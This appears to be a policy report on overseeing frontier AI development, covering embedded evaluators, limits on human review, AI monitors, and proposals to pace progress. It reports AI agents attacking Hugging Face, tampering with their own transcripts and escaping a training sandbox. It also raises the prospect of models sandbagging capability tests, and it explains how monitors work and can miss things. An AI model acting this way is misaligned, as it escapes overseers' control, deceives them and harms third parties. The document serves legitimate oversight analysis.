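The directors gave the public and the staff almost no explanation for removing Altman. A law firm's review later concluded that they had acted within their discretion but that his conduct had not required his removal. Employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The board was poorly informed too. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said they had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

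Employees are among an AI company's main assets and can resign together, so a board that loses their support may lose the company, whatever its legal powers. A threat to resign would be less effective against a regulator with authority over the whole industry. If an agency had forbidden OpenAI to run a dangerous model, the employees could not have escaped the rule by moving to Microsoft. Staff can also use this threat to push a company towards caution, but in 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided with the chief executive.

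### What embedded evaluators do

OpenAI's directors in 2023 lacked information more than authority, and embedded evaluators are supposed to supply that information. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier company host a team of these evaluators. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. They would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei committed Anthropic to the plan, and Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

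Evaluators publish their findings but have no power to stop anything. Under the White House Accord, the board committee that receives their reports would have to act on them. Together they could have the knowledge and authority to govern, but the company chooses both the evaluators and the committee.

Earlier outside reviewers had much less access. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, its non-public evidence consisted of existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Reviewers who work this way mostly learn what the company chose to write down or what they thought to ask about. A reviewer who sits among employees may also overhear things neither side thought to mention.

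### Anthropic and METR

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessors. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR may publicly dispute them. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what reviewers could publish because they feared trade secrets would leak. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

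Anthropic is setting up three tiers of outside evaluators with different terms, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. One of them is SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

Ramos asks who selects the evaluators, and in this case Anthropic did. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company's stated conditions include real independence, with no shares in the company and no financial dependence on it. METR says it takes no payment for risk assessments, though companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR depends on that access, and a company that disliked its reports could decline to invite it back.

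So far METR has been willing to contradict its host, Anthropic. In a review published in May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from the company's models automating research was very low. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

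This threshold is the point at which AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to produce two years of progress in one. The company said in its August report that it did not believe it had reached the threshold. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez explains that by the time it does, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. An evaluator who dates the crossing earlier than the company does therefore implies that these protections may have been due sooner.

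METR's review appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date of the models it described. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists the internal models METR examined, and two of them finished training between August and October. A reviewer given one package of documents in July would not have known about either. METR's staff could follow the newer models because the staff were still embedded at Anthropic, and their report on the company's acceleration, published the same day, described the situation in October. Careful analysis still takes time when reviewers are embedded, but it is less out of date when it appears.

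Because of Anthropic's redactions, the public has to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. The table shows readers how much is missing but doesn't let them check the reasoning. A regulator or board committee with the right to read the full version could check it without revealing anything to competitors.

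### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI promised them "deep access", including to source code, training data and monitoring systems, and linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord. In the same week California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

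The assignments, which Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are narrower than Altman's promise. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice. METR, which had proposed a broader survey, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Transluce has six weeks to judge the company's own alignment tests and may not publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz welcomes the work but points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, which was the first task Amodei described.

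The evaluators' access to employees is also limited. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

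This would discourage an employee from sharing bad news, since OpenAI would probably find out who had talked. OpenAI had also recently dismissed three safety employees, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, colleagues may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

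OpenAI replies that there are no agreed standards for embedded assessments yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and OpenAI may not demand that Apollo cut a finding just because it is unfavourable. All of this fits an honest pilot. But by the end of November, Anthropic had come close to what it promised in September and OpenAI had not.

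### Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. American nuclear power plants have similar resident inspectors, who work on site every day and can go almost anywhere in the plant. But bank examiners and nuclear inspectors work for government agencies, which can restrict a bank's business or order a reactor to shut down. The bank or plant does not choose them and cannot remove them.

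Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the comparison with banking counts against Anthropic, because big banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established procedure. He says that six people with an employee's access also receive as many documents as an employee does, and that some will go unread.

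Having many examiners is not enough either. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on trades made from its London office, while the main federal bank regulator had about 65 examiners stationed at the bank. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left important information about the trades out of its reports, and that the examiners had failed to follow up on warning signs in the reports they did receive. Supervisors noticed more at Silicon Valley Bank but still did too little. When the bank collapsed in March 2023, 31 of their findings were unresolved.

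Ramos wants governments to build their own independent oversight institution. She notes that an executive order already asks frontier companies to let the government examine their models for up to 30 days before giving other trusted partners access. Using such a short period well, she says, would take enormous public expertise. Even with some of the most experienced evaluators in the field, METR needed 11 weeks inside Anthropic to answer essentially one question. A new agency would take longer at first, and it would have to hire from the same small group of people.

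## Keeping humans in charge of AI work

Six evaluators can study how a company runs its models, but they cannot follow thousands of agents minute by minute. That job falls to the company's staff or the model's users. The term "human oversight" covers several different jobs, including these, and some become impractical much sooner than others.

Suppose a hospital wants an agent to delete duplicate patient records. Under *approval*, a clerk confirms every deletion before it happens. Under *supervision*, she watches the deletions as the agent makes them, ready to stop it. Under *direction*, she tells the agent what counts as a duplicate, goes home, and reads its report in the morning.

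Requiring the clerk's approval is the only way to prevent the first wrong deletion, but it also limits the agent to her speed. Supervision works if she notices a mistake early enough for stopping the agent to help. With direction, she learns of a mistake the next day, and only if the agent's own report shows it.

Users of AI agents have been moving away from approving each action. Anthropic studied its coding agent, Claude Code, and found that in the longest sessions, the time it worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The increase was smooth across model releases, so better models are probably not the whole explanation. Compared with beginners, experienced users more often let the agent act without asking and also interrupted it more often, which is consistent with a shift from approval to supervision.

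AI companies are making the same change in their own research, though people still choose the tasks. By Anthropic's measure, its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that "leads" means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. OpenAI says it has built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

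### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the risk, the setting and how independently the system operates. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and ignore or reverse that output, and they must be able to stop it safely with a stop button or something similar. Developers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily.

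Most of the EU AI Act's human oversight rules concern supervision. They require human approval mainly for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a police list. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can exempt the police and border authorities. The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

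Because the high-risk rules were postponed, Article 14 will not apply to hiring software until December 2027. It also does not cover research agents inside an AI company, because AI research is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. It therefore would not have required OpenAI to have anyone watching the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

### How many reviewers approval would take

Anthropic has published enough about its operations for a rough estimate. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The estimate assumes that each agent takes ten consequential actions an hour, such as changing shared code or starting an experiment, and that a reviewer can check thirty an hour, or one every two minutes.

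The agents would take 300,000 consequential actions an hour, and checking them all would require 10,000 reviewers on duty. Because the agents run all 168 hours of the week and each reviewer works 40, the company would need 42,000 reviewers. If a staff of 500 all worked the same shift, they could check 5% of the actions taken during it, or about 1.2% of the week's actions.

Ten consequential actions an hour is a guess, but it may not be far off. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August. If those 30,000 agents made all of them, each made about 45 an hour, and ten an hour would mean that fewer than a quarter were consequential.

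Random checks on 1.2% of actions are much more likely to catch repeated misconduct than a single bad act. If an agent's misconduct takes 100 separate actions, there is about a 70% chance that reviewers check at least one of them. If reviewers recognise only half of the bad actions they check, the chance of catching the agent drops to about 45%. If the misconduct takes one action, such as deleting the only copy of some data, the checks will almost certainly miss it.

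A company could instead require human approval only for irreversible actions. If one consequential action in a thousand were irreversible, there would be 300 to review an hour. With 100 reviewers on duty, each action could get twenty minutes of review, and a staff of 420 could cover the whole week. The hard part would be identifying these actions. Software can withhold permission for the obvious ones, such as publishing a model's weights or erasing backups, but an agent may do irreversible damage in a way that nobody thought to list.

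### Whether reviewers catch errors

Having enough reviewers does not help if they approve things they should refuse. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, a rule an agency can get around by having an employee click a button. Fourteen require officials to keep their discretion. The other seven require human involvement to be "meaningful", but none defines the word precisely.

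Green found little evidence that people can do what these policies require. London police testing a live facial recognition system judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often overrode software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant. They typically did so to detain people whose scores favored release, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. In a more encouraging case, child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors.

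Much of this evidence is about predictions that a reviewer cannot check at the time, such as a judge's prediction of whether a defendant will commit another crime. By contrast, a programmer can run an agent's code to see whether it works. But in newer experiments, people still missed errors on tasks that had right answers.

In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73%, compared with 85% for the other half.

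Jacob Beck and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, *Bias in the Loop* (2025), in which 2,784 people checked annotations that an AI system had suggested. Some participants had to correct any error they flagged, and they accepted more wrong suggestions, presumably because finding an error meant more work. A company that requires a written justification for every refusal but none for approvals might get the same result. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it.

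In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave gave people reasoning problems and an AI assistant they could consult. In their first study, people with the assistant scored 25 percentage points higher than people working alone when it was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. An assistant that is nearly always right would therefore help on average, but in the rare cases where it fails, which is when an overseer is supposed to be useful, its users would do worse than they would have done alone.

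None of these participants was a professional reviewer of AI agents, and the researchers set the error rate far higher than it is likely to be at work. Rarer errors might make the job harder, since a reviewer who has approved thousands of harmless actions in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be different.

Green wants an agency to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, show evidence that its planned human oversight works, and win public approval before it starts. His proposal, which does not call for algorithms to decide alone, replaces thousands of hurried judgments with one careful one. This suits a sentencing tool that stays the same for years, but with AI agents whose underlying model changes every few months, the public might finish reviewing a system just as the agency stops using it.

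### How long it took to notice

The incidents of 2026 give some idea of how quickly people notice when agents go wrong. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, nine days after the attack began. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), the company had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour in the tests where the incident started.

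The Australian government took far longer to learn that one of its health portals had been breached. The breach, which involved Medicare, the country's public health insurance, happened on 18 June, but the government did not receive a report until 10 September, 84 days later. The dates don't show how much of the delay was spent noticing the breach and how much was spent deciding to report it. Either way, the government could not respond until it knew about the breach.

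OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring. In September, a model in training reached the live internet from an environment that should have been closed. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that an automated monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still going. When OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour from July, its new monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face.

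| Incident | Delay measured | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Australian health portal, 18 June | Breach to government being told | 84 days |
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Start of attack to OpenAI's attribution | 9 days |
| Hugging Face, replayed with new monitors | Escape to alert | about 30 minutes |
| Training run, September | Escape to human review | about 18 minutes |

OpenAI ran the replay itself, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check of it. An incident is also easier to catch after three months of studying it. The September case is better evidence because the monitors had to deal with it as it happened, though it was a single event that OpenAI chose to publicise.

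The improvement is still large. At the ten consequential actions an hour assumed earlier, 1,200 agents would take about 2.6 million actions in nine days and 3,600 in 18 minutes. People could plausibly reconstruct 3,600 actions and repair the damage. But one of those actions might do serious harm, so supervision at this speed still depends on barriers that hold for the first 18 minutes.

### The case for permanent oversight

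People who want humans to keep the final say permanently can point out that nobody knows how to verify an AI system's values. Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence if the system can tell it is being tested. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that AI was becoming harder for people to understand and control, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). Chan and colleagues, who include Pachocki, warn that a misaligned system could "poison" the development of its successors. If AI did all the work on the next model, a fault could pass from one generation to the next without anyone outside the process having a chance to object.

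Irreversible errors are another reason for people to keep a veto. A reviewer who wrongly blocks a safe action loses the company some time, but one who wrongly approves a dangerous action may allow harm that can't be undone. This can justify requiring human approval even when the reviewer is worse than the machine on average, as long as her mistakes are mostly needless refusals. The London police erred by approving too readily, so the argument holds only if reviewers' habits and incentives favour refusal.

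Both of these arguments could stop applying if researchers learned to verify an AI system's values and reliability, because human approval would then add little safety. The argument from self-government would still apply. A colony with an excellent foreign governor may still want independence, because its people want to make their own laws and be able to change them. People might likewise refuse to hand government over to AI systems, even ones that always governed well.

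Chan and colleagues point out that a ruler who needs soldiers, officials and engineers also needs their cooperation, which they can withhold. If machines do those jobs, fewer people have to agree before somebody can seize control of a state. This is a strong reason to keep humans in the parts of government that use force or decide who holds office, but not much of a reason to have a human approve every change to a company's software.

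### Why oversight may become nominal

The first argument against relying on permanent oversight is that it slows work down. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review is already the bottleneck on Anthropic's output. The company calls this an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the remaining parts come to account for most of the total time.

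For example, a piece of software might once have taken eight days to write and two to review. If AI cuts the writing to half a day, the whole job takes two and a half days, and review accounts for 80% of it. Faster writing alone can't bring the total below two days. A rival that skips review finishes in half a day, five times as fast.

The rival can gain most of this advantage by keeping the same form and signature but giving the reviewer ten minutes instead of two days. An outsider, or a regulator checking for compliance, would still see a human approving every change. Green warns that such oversight also shifts blame from the people who chose the system to the employee who clicked the button.

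People may also lose the skills that oversight requires. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the centres adopted the tool and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the decline, but the doctors were experienced and the decline appeared within months.

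In a randomised experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, published by Anthropic in January 2026, 52 programmers, most of them junior, completed tasks with a software library they had not used before. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, against 67% for those without one, and the gap was widest on questions about debugging. A programmer who has never learned to find faults in code will not be much use reviewing an agent's work. AI companies will have to train their future reviewers deliberately if routine work no longer teaches them this skill.

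Removing people from the work also removes delays that happened to be useful. In a comment quoted by Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation argues that human delays used to create a buffer between one model and the next, which gave researchers time to probe the new model and others time to strengthen their defences. Hammond wants developers to create such buffers on purpose, like a waiting period.

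These objections apply much more strongly to humans approving routine work than to humans setting direction. The number of routine actions grows with the number of agents, so a fixed staff checks a smaller share each time a company adds more agents. The number of decisions about goals need not grow in the same way. The Decoder describes one scenario Anthropic considers, in which humans keep control of direction while companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. Each person would then answer for the output of 100 to 1,000 workers. Executives already do that, though they rely on managers, accountants and auditors to keep them informed.

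### AI systems that watch AI systems

AI companies now rely mainly on other AI systems to oversee AI work. At Anthropic, an automated monitor checks every action by an agent on the platform before it takes effect, usually within seconds. In August the monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or some 21,000 over the month. A different system examines agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, of which about 50 reach a human.

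One person could probably read 50 transcripts in a week, so the shortage of reviewers disappears. But people now see only one in 2,000 of the transcripts that the first automated check flagged as suspicious. If the later checks rank cases badly, the staff will spend the week on harmless transcripts and can't tell what they missed.

Diario TI describes a similar sequence at OpenAI. Detectors that need little computing power first look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. A second AI model then reads the recent conversation, and an investigating agent can go through the whole record. For sensitive work, a further automated check compares that record with network logs before a person is alerted. OpenAI also sends the next stage a random 5% of the activity that the first detectors classify as harmless, because it does not yet know whether they recognise unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

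The comparison with network logs matters because an agent can falsify its own record. Chan and colleagues note that the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to tamper with their transcripts, and say that using AI reliably for oversight is an unsolved problem. A monitor built from the same model as the agents it watches may share their blind spots or cooperate with them. Human auditors can collude too, but they usually work for a separate employer and risk their careers if they do.

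AI can be useful where its work is easy to check. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. Success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to about the highest level the test can measure within fifteen months. A reviewer who used to take a claimed result on trust could now have AI rerun it, and inspect the new run herself if the numbers differed.

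This leaves humans in control only if they can discover that the monitors are wrong and act without the monitors' help. Staff could plant known violations among the agents' work and count how many the monitors report. They could also read randomly chosen transcripts, including ones that no monitor flagged. And they need a way to shut the agents down that does not rely on software the agents can change. These checks let people test the monitors and investigate their warnings. If the company lacks them, it has handed supervision to AI, and its staff only receive reports.

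OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, lists monitoring alongside sandboxes, alignment tests and safeguards that block actions. This combination is sensible because an escape that the monitor misses does less harm if the next barrier holds. But all of these barriers become harder to judge as the systems inside them grow more capable, a problem OpenAI's leaders took up twelve days later.

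### Limiting how far AI exceeds people

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people's own capabilities grow. They also want developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The test for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

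Altman and Brockman want to limit how far even a perfectly aligned AI gets ahead of people, because something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Their proposal would restrict this gap so that oversight remained possible, whereas most oversight proposals accept whatever gap opens and look for better ways to monitor AI despite it. The position is closer to the argument from self-government than to the argument from safety, and it is striking for a company that sells increasingly capable AI.

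The measure they favour, alongside other evaluations, is perplexity, which they call their closest approximation of a model's IQ. Perplexity records how well a language model predicts text. If a model assigns probability pᵢ to each of the N tokens that actually come next, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that always gave the correct token a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10, the same as if it were choosing at random among ten options. Better models have lower perplexity. The measure takes little compute to calculate and changes smoothly as models improve, which are useful properties in a shared standard. OpenAI has begun publishing its own progress on perplexity.

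Perplexity is less suited to a limit defined "relative to people". Language models already predict text better than humans do, so the human score does not mark the point at which AI becomes hard to control. Scores are comparable only if developers use the same text and account for differences in how their models divide it into tokens. Perplexity also mostly reflects a model's initial training. Developers can later make the model far more capable without improving its score, by teaching it to use tools or running a thousand copies together. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were dangerous partly because they worked as a group. The proposal's "other evaluations" would have to cover all of this, but it does not specify them.

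OpenAI also has a commercial interest in shared limits. It says its September pause in training and evaluation came at "a real competitive cost" and that it did not know whether other developers were working to comparable standards. With a shared limit, it would not have to slow down alone. This interest does not make the idea wrong, and rivals with the same worry might welcome it.

The proposal doesn't specify a numerical limit or who would enforce it. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called it "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, and said society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming. Legislatures and public consultations would have to make that decision, and they have needed years to settle much narrower questions about AI. Until they decide, each developer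 will keep setting its own limit.

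## Slowing development deliberately

Legislatures and public consultations need years to settle questions such as how to govern transformative AI, and pacing is meant to give them more time by slowing AI's improvement. Most other remedies, such as standing authority, instead make institutions respond faster.

In the earlier calculation, making the doubling time twice as long helps exactly as much as halving the response time. If developers slowed from one doubling every four months to one every eight, a capability would grow about fivefold during an 18-month response instead of 23-fold. The legislature would achieve the same reduction by finishing in nine months. Over a 40-month response, the slowdown would mean 32-fold growth instead of about a thousandfold.

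Slower progress also helps every institution at once, whereas a faster legislature doesn't help a hospital repair its software or researchers work out why a model cheats on its tests. But nobody can set the doubling time directly. A government or company has to limit something else, such as the computing power used for research or the models that help with it, and hope that this slows progress.

### From the employees' letter to a draft law

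In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter about the automation of AI research. They warned that capabilities might soon outrun people's ability to understand or control AI, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

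Such a letter can be signed both by people who want AI development to stop immediately and by people who only want the ability to slow or stop it. The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta AI. Fist and Khan report in *should we pace ai self improvement* that the number of signatories later passed 1,300 and that the official OpenAI and Anthropic accounts posted messages of support.

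On 12 September Amodei went further and called on the industry to slow down, because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer and a swarm of agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, equally misaligned, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

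He also explained why he had seen little sense in the pause that others proposed in 2023. The models of that time could barely deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, so researchers could have learned little about those dangers from them. Current models do misbehave in these ways, and Amodei thinks that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. The argument is reasonable, but researchers will learn more from next year's models than from this year's, so a company could keep using the same reasoning to put off slowing down.

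His second essay, on 30 November, turned the idea into an outline for legislation. It has five principles, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises along with the steps Anthropic has taken on its own:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the risks before they start training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release, and disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outside testers examine the models. The government can block a release, and also training or internal use.
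3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives outside assessors employee-like access.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A company has to wait before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** An agency sets capability thresholds and blocks models that cross one without matching safety and security.

The second principle lets a government block a model only if testers find an unacceptable risk. Under the fifth, the agency could also block a model because it was too capable for its developer's safeguards, even if nobody had found an imminent danger. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary on the essay, notes that Amodei prefers this kind of blocking to caps on computing power.

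Zvi Mowshowitz supports most of this but doubts that the first principle would restrain a company that wanted to get around it. He points out that Anthropic already writes one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and keeps another, its Responsible Scaling Policy, for its own use. Requiring a company to report risks is much easier than requiring it to be frank about them.

### Pauses and shares of computing power

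A week after the employees' letter, the AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier*, which sets out four options for domestic regulation. The group, which also published *AI 2027*, calls the options tentative, having worked on them for about a week. It would start with the simplest and move to better rules as the government learned to run them.

The simplest option, which the group regards as a stopgap, is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to spend all their computing power on serving outside customers. An auditor would have little to interpret, because any other use of a chip would break the rule. Customers would keep the AI they already had, and companies would keep earning money from it. Some progress would continue, since researchers could still find ways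 to run existing models more efficiently, and companies could stockpile training data for later use.

Its second option sets minimum shares, such as 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research. A company with 1,000 chips would use at least 700 to serve customers and at least 250 for the safety research. It would have at most 50 left for everything that makes the next model better, including training it.

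The company would have to publish the safety research because auditors cannot easily tell it apart from capabilities research. For instance, a method for making a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. Compulsory publication means auditors do not have to distinguish the two, because a company that used the 250 chips to improve its product would be paying for research it had to share with every competitor.

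Publication could discourage safety researchers from working with a company's best models and code, because the published work would reveal how they are built. The AI Futures Project would therefore start at about 5%, let auditors approve some redactions, and raise the share only if the research proved useful.

The customer share has a different loophole. An outside firm could rent a company's model, use it to generate training data and sell the data back. The company would appear only to have served a customer. To prevent this, the group would bar companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on their customers' data. Auditors with extensive internal access would check the accounts, and protected whistleblowers could report what the auditors missed.

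A percentage is also a weak limit on a growing company. If the company in the example bought ten times as many chips, the 5% left for capabilities would grow from 50 chips to 500. To hold capabilities research steady, a government would have to keep raising the minimums. The group suggests adjusting them based on measured capability, perhaps using the Epoch Capabilities Index. Companies might then train their models to do badly on the tests, but the group thinks assessors could detect this by giving a model extra training on AI research tasks and checking whether hidden ability appeared.

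### Older models and waiting periods

The other tools act more directly on the feedback loop. Under the third option from the AI Futures Project, companies could use an AI model in their research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. At the four-month doubling rate, a newly trained model would be almost five times as capable as the newest model that companies could use in their research.

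This rule would probably put models in public use before their developers could use them for research. Usually, staff work first with models that outsiders may not know exist. Under the rule, legislators, journalists and independent researchers could see how a model behaved in time to object to its role in building the next one. The rule would also delay the point at which an AI system could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals.

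Because researchers must work with an older model, the rule slows progress only slightly if AI contributes little to research, but greatly if AI is driving an intelligence explosion. People who doubt that recursive self-improvement will take off therefore have less reason to oppose the rule, since they should expect it to change very little. In the group's modelling, the rule allowed faster progress than the compute shares at lower levels of capability and slower progress at higher ones.

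Auditors enforcing the rule would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research. Suppose an engineer asks a new model to fix a data-processing tool that both the billing department and the training team use. A strict auditor would forbid this, but a lenient one would leave the company an easy way around the rule. An exception for safety research raises the same problem that compulsory publication is meant to avoid.

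Amodei's waiting period is a shorter version of this idea. He regards recursive self-improvement as a spectrum, from code for filtering data to models that build their successors without human involvement (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). A waiting period restricts when a company may use the model, so it doesn't require saying exactly where on that spectrum research becomes too automated.

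The law would still need to define what makes a model "significantly" more capable and when its training ends. A company could make a series of small improvements and claim that none was significant. It could also keep training one model indefinitely, so that the clock never started. Anthropic's trial cannot show how well a legal definition would withstand such tactics, because Anthropic applies the rule to itself and has no reason to look for loopholes in a promise it can withdraw.

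Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, considers Anthropic's 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes that AI escapes human control after six more generations of models, and that all progress stops during each wait. Six 14-day waits would then delay the loss of control by 84 days. Under the same assumptions, the proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by one to one and a half years, close to the extra year or two Amodei wants. Both delays are upper limits, because a company would continue its research with older models during each wait.

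The effect of a fixed wait also depends on how quickly new models arrive. If a company produces one every four months, a 14-day wait lengthens each round by at most 12%, and a 90-day wait would lengthen it by up to 75%. If AI cut the round to two weeks, a 14-day wait would double it. Anthropic's trial therefore does very little now, but it could matter more during an acceleration, when a legislature would have no time to write a rule requiring a wait.

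### A ceiling measured by perplexity

On 22 November Pachocki proposed limiting the capability of the models themselves. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most modern training methods bring out abilities a model has already acquired by learning to predict data. If so, measuring how well models predict data should show how far AI has advanced, without anyone having to guess which dangerous skill to test for.

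OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity on data it kept out of training. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*, GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to solve mathematical problems that had been open for years. Converted to perplexity, these scores mean that GPT-3.5 was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the later model among 2.1. Small changes in the score can accompany large changes in what a model can do.

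Pachocki expects further new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a value they will not go below until they reach a milestone in monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a monitor reads the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This if-then commitment lacks some essential parts. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that the proposal does not exactly define the milestone or specify how to measure it or who would verify it.

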